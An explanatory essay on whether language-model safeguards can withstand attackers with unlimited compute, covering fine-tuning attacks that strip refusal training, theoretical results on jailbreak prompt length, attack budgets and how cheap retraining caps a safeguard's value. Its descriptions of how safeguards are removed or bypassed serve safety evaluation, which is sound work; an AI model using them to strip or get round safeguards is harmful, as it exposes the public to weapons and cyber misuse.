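# Whether a safety defence can hold against unlimited compute, and how to state a red team's compute budget

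## Safeguards, attackers and how computing effort is counted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, when the model processes very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on additional data, usually far less of it, to suit the model to a purpose such as answering questions.

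Text from the internet includes material that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and a capable model can use that material to help anyone who asks. Developers therefore add safeguards, or defences, meaning anything intended to stop a model from helping with harm. People who want that help will try to get past the safeguards, and so will red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses. How long a safeguard holds depends on what these attackers can access and how many resources they have.

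### Three kinds of safeguard

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The usual method, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer fine-tunes the model towards the highly rated ones. Developers also write attacks and train the model to withstand them. They can only train against weaknesses they have already found, so attackers keep finding new ones. Refusal training also changes only when the model will use its dangerous knowledge, and leaves that knowledge in the weights.

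Some safeguards try to remove harmful knowledge from the model. A developer can filter the pre-training text so that the model never sees, for example, papers on virology, or use "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses a subject the model has already learned. Filtering is hard to do well on a collection the size of the internet, and either method can also remove useful knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

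Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check a user's request before it reaches the model or the model's answer before it reaches the user. They can block what they check, but they don't change the model's weights. Many developers use filters as well as refusal training, so that one may catch what the other misses.

Other publications classify safeguards differently. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) treats control over who may use a model as a separate category. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, distinguishes "system safeguards", which work on people who already have access, from "access safeguards", which keep people out, and adds "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective as new attacks appear. Under any of these schemes, the practical question is still how many of the safeguards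 an attacker can simply switch off.

### Service access and weight access

Most people use a model as an online service, sending text to a model on the provider's computers and getting text back. An attacker with this access can mount a prompt attack, or jailbreak, which changes only the model's input. The attack has to get past both the refusal training and the filters, and the provider can watch it happen, close the account and repair the weakness. The provider can also withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

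An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download and change. Its developer may supply filters with it, but the person who downloads the model decides whether to run them. That person can also mount a tampering attack, which changes the weights to remove a safeguard, usually by fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal training breaks down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. Removing knowledge from the model gives the attacker more work, since there is less to unlock, but an attacker with suitable data can try to teach the subject again. The attacker can also use prompt attacks, with nobody monitoring them. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a third method, in which the attacker leaves the weights alone and alters the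 model's internal calculations while it runs.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, also from OpenAI, with more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, the existing copies would still work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

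Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends training data and the provider adjusts a private copy of the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that customers can strip refusal training from closed models in this way. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that changes to weights threaten only open-weight models, on the grounds that users of a closed model cannot get at its weights. The provider can still inspect the data and run its filters over the result, so a fine-tuning service sits somewhere between open-weight and closed access.

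Theft could also turn a closed model into something like an open one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Counting computing work

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Computers usually store numbers with a fractional part as floating-point numbers, and adding two of them is one FLOP. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment" that involves such numbers. FLOPs are an amount of work, but they are easy to confuse with a very similar abbreviation that chip makers use for speed, in operations per second.

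Two estimates cover most purposes. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens the model processes:

- Running a model costs about 2 × N × D FLOPs.
- Training a model costs about 6 × N × D FLOPs.

The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that each parameter takes part in one of each for every token. This calculation is the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction is a little better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts the backward pass at about twice the work of the forward pass, or about four operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

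Pre-training a hypothetical model with 10 billion (10^10) parameters on one trillion (10^12) tokens takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. If a user then asks the model a question, and the question and answer total 1,000 tokens, running the model takes 2 × 10^10 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^13 FLOPs, three billion times less than pre-training.

The training estimate also works for fine-tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same factor of six to both stages, counting the fine-tuning tokens once for each pass the model makes over them. For the invented model, fine-tuning on one million tokens takes 6 × 10^16 FLOPs, a millionth of the compute used for pre-training. Tampering worries people because an attacker who downloads the model needs only this much smaller amount of compute to change it, since the developer has already done the pre-training that gave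 the model its knowledge.

Counting compute for reinforcement learning takes more steps, because the model first has to write the answers it will learn from. For each token of those answers, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to write it, another through a reference copy of the model, and then the training itself. If the reference copy is the same size as the model, the total is about 10 × N per token, compared with 6 × N for ordinary fine-tuning.

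Real training runs are larger than the invented one. *ÜberWeb* (2026) still calls 6ND the standard approximation. It puts Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOPs. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for any one token, so N must count only the active parameters. In the same paper, Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, which gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOPs for 17 trillion tokens. Using the full 400 billion would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

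Both estimates are rough because they leave out most of the work a model does to relate each token to the others in the text. The GPT-3 paper treats this work as usually under 10 per cent of the total. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for three Llama 2 models, with figures 12 to 20 per cent above 6ND. An error of that size hardly matters when attacks differ from one another by factors of a thousand, but the error grows with the length of the input. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted work, as a share of 2N, equals the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model). For a width of 5,000 and a text of 60,000 tokens, the share is 100 per cent, so running the model takes twice the estimated compute.

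*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes a hardware-based method of counting compute alongside the parameter-based one. The hardware-based method uses the number of chips that ran, how long they ran and at what speed. A red team that kept a record of its machines can use both methods and check whether the results match.

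### The attack budget

Compute is only one of the things an attacker spends. An attack budget is everything the attacker may use, and it has six parts:

- Compute, in FLOPs, for fine-tuning a model or for running programs that search for a successful prompt.
- Queries, the requests an attacker can send to a service before the provider limits or closes the account.
- Data, above all examples to fine-tune on. The amount can be small: Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning.
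- Money, which buys or rents most of the rest.
- Time, both the hours the machines run and the hours people work.
- Skill, in machine learning and also in the harmful subject, since somebody has to judge whether the model's answers are correct.

An attacker with plenty of compute still needs other resources, such as access and data. They cannot query a service that has closed their account, or fine-tune on examples that nobody has collected. In a prompt attack on a service, the provider's machines run the model, so the attacker's own compute may be close to zero however many attempts the attack takes. A limit in FLOPs is therefore informative about tampering but much less so about prompt attacks, where the number of queries is often the tighter limit.

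An unbounded attacker is a hypothetical attacker with no limit on compute. The idea helps test whether a protection depends on attackers having limited compute. It covers only compute, so anyone who uses it has to state the attacker's queries, data and access separately. A compute-bounded attacker uses no more than a stated amount of compute.

Tamirisa and colleagues test their safeguard against a compute-bounded attacker with unrestricted access to the weights. They assume this attacker will not use a significant fraction of the pre-training compute, since at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards instead. This is a small version of the argument from unlimited compute, and it puts a ceiling on the attacker compute that any tamper-resistant model could be guaranteed to withstand. However, their example of a reasonable limit is 500 steps of fine-tuning, which can be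 far below that ceiling. For the invented model, the fine-tuning run on one million tokens would have to grow a hundred thousand times to reach a tenth of the pre-training compute. A safeguard might withstand the small run but fail against a larger one that is still well below the ceiling, and both attackers would be "compute-bounded".

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. If they are right, calling a model's built-in safeguards "robust" without further detail is either false or too vague to check. Stating the attacker's budget makes the claim testable. Qi and colleagues compare this practice to the rating of safes, where a TL-15 certificate means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The certificate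 doesn't mean that the safe can't be opened, but a buyer can use it to work out how soon a guard has to arrive.

Estimates of effort have a similar use in AI. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate in calculating the risk the model poses. Such estimates can also show progress that a verdict of "broken" would hide. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that attackers still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. Comparing different developers' estimates is harder. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against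 biological misuse are effective, and recommends that developers report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass them.

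## The argument that unlimited compute defeats every defence

Research on tamper-resistant models usually excludes the richest attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, exclude those who "could train their own model without safeguards". *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets conditions that a defence should meet, but assumes that the attacker can't afford to train a model from scratch. It leaves attackers who can afford this to compute governance, meaning public control over large amounts of computing power. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes the same attackers and also those who could distil the model, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs.

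These exclusions rest on the belief that an attacker with enough compute will get a harmful model whatever the developer does. There are at least three arguments for this belief, and each depends on premises that have little to do with compute.

### Three versions of the argument

The retraining argument applies to open-weight and closed models alike:

1. The developer made the model by running a training procedure on a collection of data, with a finite amount of compute.
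2. An attacker with unlimited compute can run the same procedure on the same data.
3. The attacker can leave out the step that added the safeguard.
4. The attacker therefore gets an equally capable model without the safeguard.

The undoing argument applies when the attacker has the model's weights:

1. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a model of a given size has a finite number of possible settings.
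2. At least one of those settings is a capable model that helps with harm.
3. The attacker can load any setting and test what the resulting model does.
4. By trying every setting, the attacker will find a harmful one.

The input-search argument leaves the weights alone:

1. A model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many prompts up to any given length.
2. At least one of these prompts gets a harmful answer out of the protected model.
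3. The attacker has a copy of the model and its safeguards, and can recognise a harmful answer.
4. By trying every prompt on the copy, the attacker will find one that works.

Nobody could carry out either search, so they show only what is possible in principle. If a model has 10 billion parameters and stores each in 16 bits, the number of possible parameter settings has about 48 billion digits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Real attackers rely on shortcuts such as fine-tuning, which finds a harmful setting without trying them all.

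### What compute does not supply

The attacks in all three arguments need data or knowledge as well as compute. To repeat the developer's work, the attacker needs the developer's data, which may include licensed text and ratings from paid workers. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), an early proposal for models that resist harmful adaptation, distinguishes two ways to hinder harmful fine-tuning. A developer can make the model need more examples to learn the harmful task, or can make training on those examples slower. An attacker with unlimited compute can ignore the slower training but still has to find the extra examples.

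Developers can exploit this need for data by filtering documents out of the pre-training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added after pre-training. But much pre-training text comes from the public internet, so an attacker can often collect the missing documents again. The attacker may also be able to use other models' outputs. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), even a safeguarded model's outputs may help to train a harmful ability. Missing data will probably stop an attacker only when the knowledge is private, such as unpublished laboratory results.

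For either search, the attacker also needs a test for success. Someone who tries every setting of the weights must be able to tell when a model gives correct instructions for a weapon, which takes expertise or experiments. An attacker with a perfect test and unlimited compute would hardly need a model, because they could generate every possible document of up to fifty pages and keep the ones that passed. Taken literally, then, unlimited compute would defeat even a decision never to build language models, so the two searches are a poor guide to the quality of any particular safeguard.

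### Whether retraining defeats the safeguard

The retraining argument is the most realistic of the three, since companies do train capable models from scratch. But an attacker who does this avoids the original model's safeguard without defeating it. The original model still refuses the same requests, so a red team that tested it before and after would get the same results.

Henderson and colleagues even count it as a success when an attacker gives up on the released model and trains a new one. They aim to make harmful fine-tuning so costly that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model".

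A developer or government should respond differently depending on whether attackers are breaking a safeguard or training their own models. A stronger safeguard may help against the first kind of attack but will not affect the second, which only measures that make training harder, such as control over the supply of chips, can address. The safeguard may also still hold against everyone who can't afford to retrain, at least until someone who can shares the new model.

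### Whether a harmful setting exists

For most safeguards on open-weight models, the developer once had the harmful setting on its own computers. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a safeguarded model is often a modified version of an underlying model that lacks safeguards. If the developer filtered the pre-training text, there may be no such earlier version, but training a model of the same size and design on unfiltered text would also produce a harmful setting. It is hard to see how a developer could make the existence premise false while keeping a design good enough for ordinary use.

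Yet we can learn almost nothing about the released weights from the undoing argument. Tamirisa and colleagues remark that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, though this would make the model useless. The exhaustive search would succeed even against noise, because it tries every setting of the weights and doesn't use the released ones. The released weights matter only to attackers with limited compute, who need a short route from them to harmful weights.

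*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines resistance in a way that fits these attackers better. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness and the highest acceptable score. A model has "strong resistance" if its score stays at or below that limit however many steps of harmful training the attacker runs, and "weak resistance" if it stays there for at least a certain number of steps. Strong resistance is compatible with the undoing argument because it covers only training, which adjusts the weights a little at each step, and not a search through all possible weights. A defence could in theory withstand unlimited fine-tuning even if a harmful setting of the weights existed, as long as fine-tuning never reached it.

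Evidence from actual defences points the other way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues studied defences that slow harmful training down, and proved that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training by enlarging the model. The extra computation the attacker needs grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, the researchers made their own defence a hundred times stronger, and the enlargement the attacker needed rose only from about four times to about ten. At the strongest setting, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The proof covers a broad class of methods but not all of them, and the researchers suggest looking for methods that work in some other way.

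*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar limit for a newer defence, BECON, tested against an attacker with full control over fine-tuning. Harmfulness rose again when the attacker made larger adjustments at each step or went through the data 20 times, and the paper concludes that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". These attacks need far less compute than retraining, so they are more worrying for developers than the undoing argument.

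### Whether a harmful prompt exists

The input-search argument also assumes that a harmful prompt exists. A language model that picks its tokens at random gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "harmful prompt" has to mean a prompt after which a harmful answer is likely.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text. One behaves badly and has weight α, and the other behaves well and has weight 1 − α. The theorem needs three assumptions:

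- The weight α is greater than zero, however small.
- The average score of the badly behaved source never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two sources are distinguishable. On average, each new sentence from the badly behaved source gives at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which source wrote it. (The measure of evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.)

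Now choose any small margin ε above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and that the prompt needs no more than this number of sentences:

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof relies on the idea that a language model continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to have written it. Each sentence of bad behaviour in the prompt multiplies the weight of the badly behaved source, relative to the other, by about e^β. Because this relative weight grows exponentially with the number of such sentences, the prompt length needed depends on α only through its logarithm.

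For Llama models and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. If log(1/α) is 30, the badly behaved source has a weight of about one in ten trillion. With ε at 0.1, the formula implies that the attacker needs between about one and seven sentences. If further training made α a million times smaller, the attacker would need at most three more.

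Two common precautions don't change the result much. If a developer puts fixed instructions in front of every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of those instructions. A developer can also have the model write n answers and show only the best-behaved one, which adds (log n)/β to the length of the attacker's prompt. For a thousand answers and the same range of β, that is less than one and a half sentences.

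Unlike the input-search argument, the theorem does not depend on unlimited compute, because the proof constructs the prompt directly. The construction uses the badly behaved source, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute in their experiments. They still got Llama 2 13B chat, a model with refusal training, to misbehave after a few sentences. The values of α and β also come from substitutes and are rough.

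The theorem has limits that matter for dangerous knowledge. It concerns the score of the next sentence, and a model needs no expertise to write a rude or disagreeable one. A prompt can bring out behaviour the model already has but not facts it never learned, so the result is much stronger against refusal training than against filtering the pre-training text. The theorem also covers only the model, so a separate filter might still block the prompt or the answer.

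Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that most safety training only changes how likely each output is, so the model can still write anything it could write before. In their experiments on open-weight and hosted models, filters with more compute let fewer harmful answers through, but the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harmful answers by keywords, which can also appear in harmless answers, so some of the answers still counted as harmful may have been mislabelled.

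*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that filters can catch everything. It proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter running in polynomial time (the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation) can tell an attacker's prompts from innocent ones. In one version, the model shares a secret key with the attacker, which no commercial model is built to do. The theorem therefore rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but leaves open how well filters work on existing ones. The attack is possible because the defender lacks compute, and the attacker needs only about as much computing time as an innocent user.

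The length limit in the input-search argument matters more to the defender than to the attacker. Even without a limit, an attacker who tries prompts in order of length will eventually reach a harmful one if it exists. A defender who wants to show that none exists has to check every prompt, which is impossible even in principle without a limit. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that without a limit, one harmful prompt implies infinitely many, since an attacker can always lengthen a prompt that works. Blocking them one at a time would then never finish.

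### Whether the attacker has a copy

Exhaustive search requires a copy of the system that the attacker can query without limit. Attackers can have such a copy when the model is open-weight, but when it is closed, the provider still limits their queries, however much compute they have. Keeping the weights and filters private is one of the protections that do not depend on the attacker's compute, as long as nobody steals them.

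A similar model may partly replace a copy of the target model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. The attacker would then search on their own hardware and send only promising prompts to the provider. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are, and the search argument does not guarantee that a prompt that works on one will work on the other.

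### Which attackers a defence is for

Most real attackers can neither search every prompt nor pay for a new frontier model. In an online exchange about Rosati's research, a commenter asked what attack budget the work was supposed to withstand. The attack tested in one of the papers was a single pass over 10,000 examples, which the commenter called tiny compared with pre-training. The commenter thought the budget should be at least $1 million if the worry was open-source users unlocking a model, and 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of training the model from scratch if the worry was a state such as China or a large terrorist group. The commenter saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard for an attacker with that much money.

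In reply, Rosati reported having had no particular budget in mind and agreed that the attacks in the paper were very small. Rosati accepted that such defences would not affect groups that could train a model from scratch, but thought that stopping everyone with less compute would still be valuable. Rosati also described a future in which models cost billions or trillions of dollars and governments can trace large training runs. A defence that cost nearly as much to remove as the model cost to train would then be very useful, because an attacker couldn't secretly train a model from scratch instead.

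The commenter's figures are guesses, but they show that an attacker can have a large budget and still fall outside the retraining argument. For a hypothetical model that cost $100 million to train, 1 to 10 per cent is $1 million to $10 million. An attacker with $10 million can't repeat the training, so the retraining argument doesn't rule out a safeguard that stops them. The commenter is pessimistic about stopping such attackers, but that judgement is based on existing methods, and a better method could prove it wrong.

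The complaint about small tests seems right. *Deep Ignorance* similarly argues that anyone who can run an attack of 100 fine-tuning steps almost certainly has the compute, code and expertise to run more. A defence that fails just above 100 steps would therefore stop very few people who tried to break it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write that even requiring a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state developing weapons.

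### The cheapest alternative sets the cap

What remains of the argument is a claim about prices. Suppose an attacker wants a model that is capable enough for some particular harm, and has four ways to get one:

- remove the safeguard from a protected model, at cost R;
- train an equally capable model from scratch, at cost T;
- distil another model, at cost D;
- adapt an existing model that has no effective safeguard, at cost U.

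An attacker who cares only about money will pay the smallest of R, T, D and U. A better safeguard raises only R, so its protective value is capped at the smallest of T, D and U. Once R exceeds that cap, strengthening the safeguard further doesn't increase what the attacker has to pay.

The cap falls as training gets cheaper. Take a model that would cost $40 million to retrain, with a safeguard that would cost $4 million to remove. Suppose that every two years the price of compute halves, and that better training methods cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to a quarter. Retraining then gets eight times cheaper every two years. Removal gets only two times cheaper, if the better methods don't help with fine-tuning. These rates are invented for the example. Leaving distillation and unprotected models aside for the moment, the costs would develop like this:

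| Years after release | Retraining | Removing the safeguard | What the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | $4 million | $4 million, to remove it |
| 2 | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million, to remove it |
| 4 | $625,000 | $1 million | $625,000, to retrain |
| 6 | $78,000 | $500,000 | $78,000, to retrain |

By the fourth year the safeguard no longer affects this attacker, although nobody has broken it. A safeguard twice as hard to remove would double the attacker's cost at release and after two years, but would make no difference after four. If better training methods also made fine-tuning cheaper, removal would cost less than the table shows, and the safeguard might affect the attacker for longer but give less protection.

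Retraining may not be the cheapest alternative even at the start. If the attacker could distil a good enough model for $1 million, the $4 million safeguard would add no more protection than one that cost $1 million to remove. An unprotected model could lower the cap much further because, as Henderson and colleagues point out, malicious actors can use an equally capable model if one is openly available. The protection that one developer's safeguard can add is therefore limited by what other developers release. In the example, a rival model that takes $10,000 to adapt would cut the cap from $40 million to $10,000 on the day it came out.

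An attacker could also create the unprotected alternative. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that someone who has stripped the safeguards from a model can pass the result on to many users. The first attacker might pay $4 million to remove the safeguards, and everyone after that only the cost of a download. A developer worried about many small attackers therefore has to consider whether a single rich one would publish the stripped model.

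The cap depends on the harm. A weak unprotected model may be good enough for writing fraudulent emails but not for designing a weapon, so the same safeguard can be worthless against fraud and valuable against weapon design. The developer's training bill may also be too high an estimate of the cap, because an attacker who needs only a narrow ability could train a smaller model for far less.

Attackers also have to consider expertise and the risk of detection, not only money. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and technical expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Retraining usually takes more of both, and a government may be more likely to notice it. An attacker who wants to stay hidden might therefore prefer to remove the defence, even if that costs more than retraining.

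Governments can also raise the cap by using export controls on chips to make retraining more expensive. Henderson and colleagues observe that such controls may restrict pre-training but don't necessarily prevent small-scale adaptation once the weights are available. A tamper-resistant safeguard makes removal more expensive but doesn't change the cost of retraining. Since the attacker chooses whichever costs less, a government that restricts chips gains little if safeguards on open-weight models remain cheap to remove.

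## Protections that do not depend on how much compute the attacker has

Some codes are secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and time, a property called information-theoretic security. Computer scientists have found other protections with the same property. The classic examples are simple enough to work through by hand, and they help in judging which protections on AI models are equally strong.

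### Secrets that computing cannot recover

The one-time pad is a way of sending secret messages. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a key, which is a list of random letters as long as the message. They number the letters from 0 for A to 25 for Z. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25. With the key LCH, the message YES becomes JGZ:

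| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Y (24) | E (4) | S (18) |
| Key | L (11) | C (2) | H (7) |
| Text sent | J (9) | G (6) | Z (25) |

The receiver subtracts the key and reads YES. An eavesdropper who intercepts JGZ can try all 17,576 possible keys, but this produces every possible three-letter text exactly once. The key WGB, for example, turns JGZ into NAY. Since all keys were equally likely, the eavesdropper learns only the length of the message. Claude Shannon set out the mathematical theory of such systems in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and used it to prove the one-time pad secure.

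The proof requires a key that is random, secret and never used twice. If the sender uses one key for two messages, an eavesdropper can subtract one intercepted text from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. That difference is often enough to work out both. Users therefore have to share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined. Most modern encryption uses short keys instead, and relies on attackers having limited compute.

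A secret key stored in only one place can also get lost, but each extra copy gives an attacker another chance to steal it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, solved this by dividing a secret into n pieces, any k of which are enough to recover it. Anyone with only k − 1 pieces learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret remains equally likely.

When k is 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and numbers wrap round at 11 as hours do at 12. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The three pieces are 1, 6 and 0. Two points fix a line, so any two holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the secret. Someone who has only the first piece can draw a line from it to any secret from 0 to 10, and has no reason to prefer one line to another. For larger k, the owner uses a curve with k − 1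 random coefficients.

With five pieces and k = 3, the owner can recover the secret after losing two pieces, and thieves who see two of the remaining three learn nothing. But thieves who get three pieces can recover the secret, so the scheme depends on the holders not colluding and not all being careless.

### Ten guesses at a four-digit code

A thief finds a phone that has a random four-digit code and locks permanently after ten wrong guesses. There are 10,000 possible codes, so ten different guesses have a 0.1 per cent chance of including the right one. A faster computer doesn't help, because the thief has no data from which to calculate the code.

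Real phones offer a similar protection. According to Apple, an iPhone with the "Erase Data" setting on deletes its contents after ten wrong passcodes in a row, and repeating the same wrong passcode doesn't use up another attempt. A separate part of the hardware, the Secure Enclave, also enforces longer and longer delays between guesses, and restarting the phone doesn't cancel them. The owner therefore has to trust the hardware that counts the guesses, and risks losing everything on the phone if a child playing with the lock screen enters too many wrong passcodes.

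The 0.1 per cent figure also holds only if the code is random. People often choose codes such as 1234, and a thief will try those first. For online passwords, NIST, the American standards agency, recommends a blocklist long enough to exclude the passwords attackers are likely to guess before reaching the attempt limit.

If the thief could copy the phone's data and test codes on another computer, the limit would no longer apply, and 10,000 guesses would take almost no time. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* describes a "significant gap" between the passwords needed against such offline guessing and those that suffice when a service limits guesses. Unlimited compute makes offline guessing trivial but gives an online attacker no extra guesses. An online attacker with unlimited queries could try every code in turn, even on a slow machine.

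### Catching a liar who can compute anything

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a mathematical statement is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, allowed the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier only a modest amount. They required that the verifier almost always accept a true statement from an honest prover, and almost never accept a false one, whatever the prover does.

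Svensson (2018), in *Computational Complexity*, gives an example about networks of numbered points joined by lines. Two networks count as the same if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose the prover says that two large networks are different, and the verifier can't check this directly. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, renumbers its points at random, and asks the prover which network it came from.

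If the networks are different, a prover with enough compute can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the renumbered network is equally likely to have come from either, so a lying prover has to guess and is right half the time. The liar's chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh coin tosses is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar protocol from number theory, in which the verifier sends n challenges at once and a liar passes with probability 2^−n. They observe that the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses, and doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works.

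Both protocols require hiding the coin tosses from the prover, but not all interactive proofs do. Svensson describes another protocol for the same problem in which the prover sees every toss. Renumbering the two networks produces about twice as many distinct networks if they are different as if they are the same. Taking lists of four networks turns this factor of 2 into a factor of 16. The verifier picks a random test that few lists pass and asks the prover for a list that passes. If the prover is lying, the chance that any valid list passes is at most one in four, and no amount of computing can find a list that doesn't exist. An honest prover succeeds at least two-thirds of the time, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test.

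The number of attempts matters here too, because a liar who could restart the 20-round conversation as often as they liked would pass by luck after about a million starts on average.

In these examples, the attacker lacks either information or attempts, and computing can't supply them. (In Svensson's second protocol, the liar usually lacks a valid answer, because none exists.) The information must be impossible to work out from what the attacker already has, as a random key is. The prime factors of a large published number are hard to find, but they follow from the number, so an attacker with unlimited compute would find them.

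### Perfect defences that are useless

A program that refuses every request is also secure against unlimited compute, provided it contains nothing an attacker could recover. An open-weight language model trained to refuse everything isn't secure in this way, because its knowledge is still in the weights and fine-tuning can recover it. Overwriting the weights with random noise removes that knowledge, but it also removes all the model's other abilities.

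If security were defined without regard to usefulness, these two defences would rank above every real one. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore judge a safeguard by two scores, one for safety after an attack and one for general ability. They test dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model full of noise would get about 25 per cent of four-option questions right by chance, which is ideal for safety when the questions are about bioweapons but shows no general ability when they are about history.

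A definition can deal with this by having the defender state both how much harmful ability an attacker in a given class may recover and how much ordinary ability the protected model must keep. A safeguard succeeds only if it meets both limits. The second limit matters even for serious proposals. *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier tests in which the tamper-resistance method of Tamirisa and colleagues made models less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects.

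### Knowledge that is missing from the model

If a fact is neither in a model's weights nor available anywhere else, an attacker is in the same position as the eavesdropper without the key. The main way to keep dangerous facts out of the weights is to filter the pre-training text. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* searched each document for a list of suspicious terms and sent the few documents that contained any of them to a small language model for review. The whole process used less than 1 per cent as much compute as training.

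The stricter version of the filter removed about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents, many of them presumably harmless, but the researchers measured no loss of ability outside the filtered subject. They warn that removing so much text could still affect the model in ways that standard tests miss. The filtering also means that a vaccine researcher can't get help with the filtered subject from the model's own knowledge.

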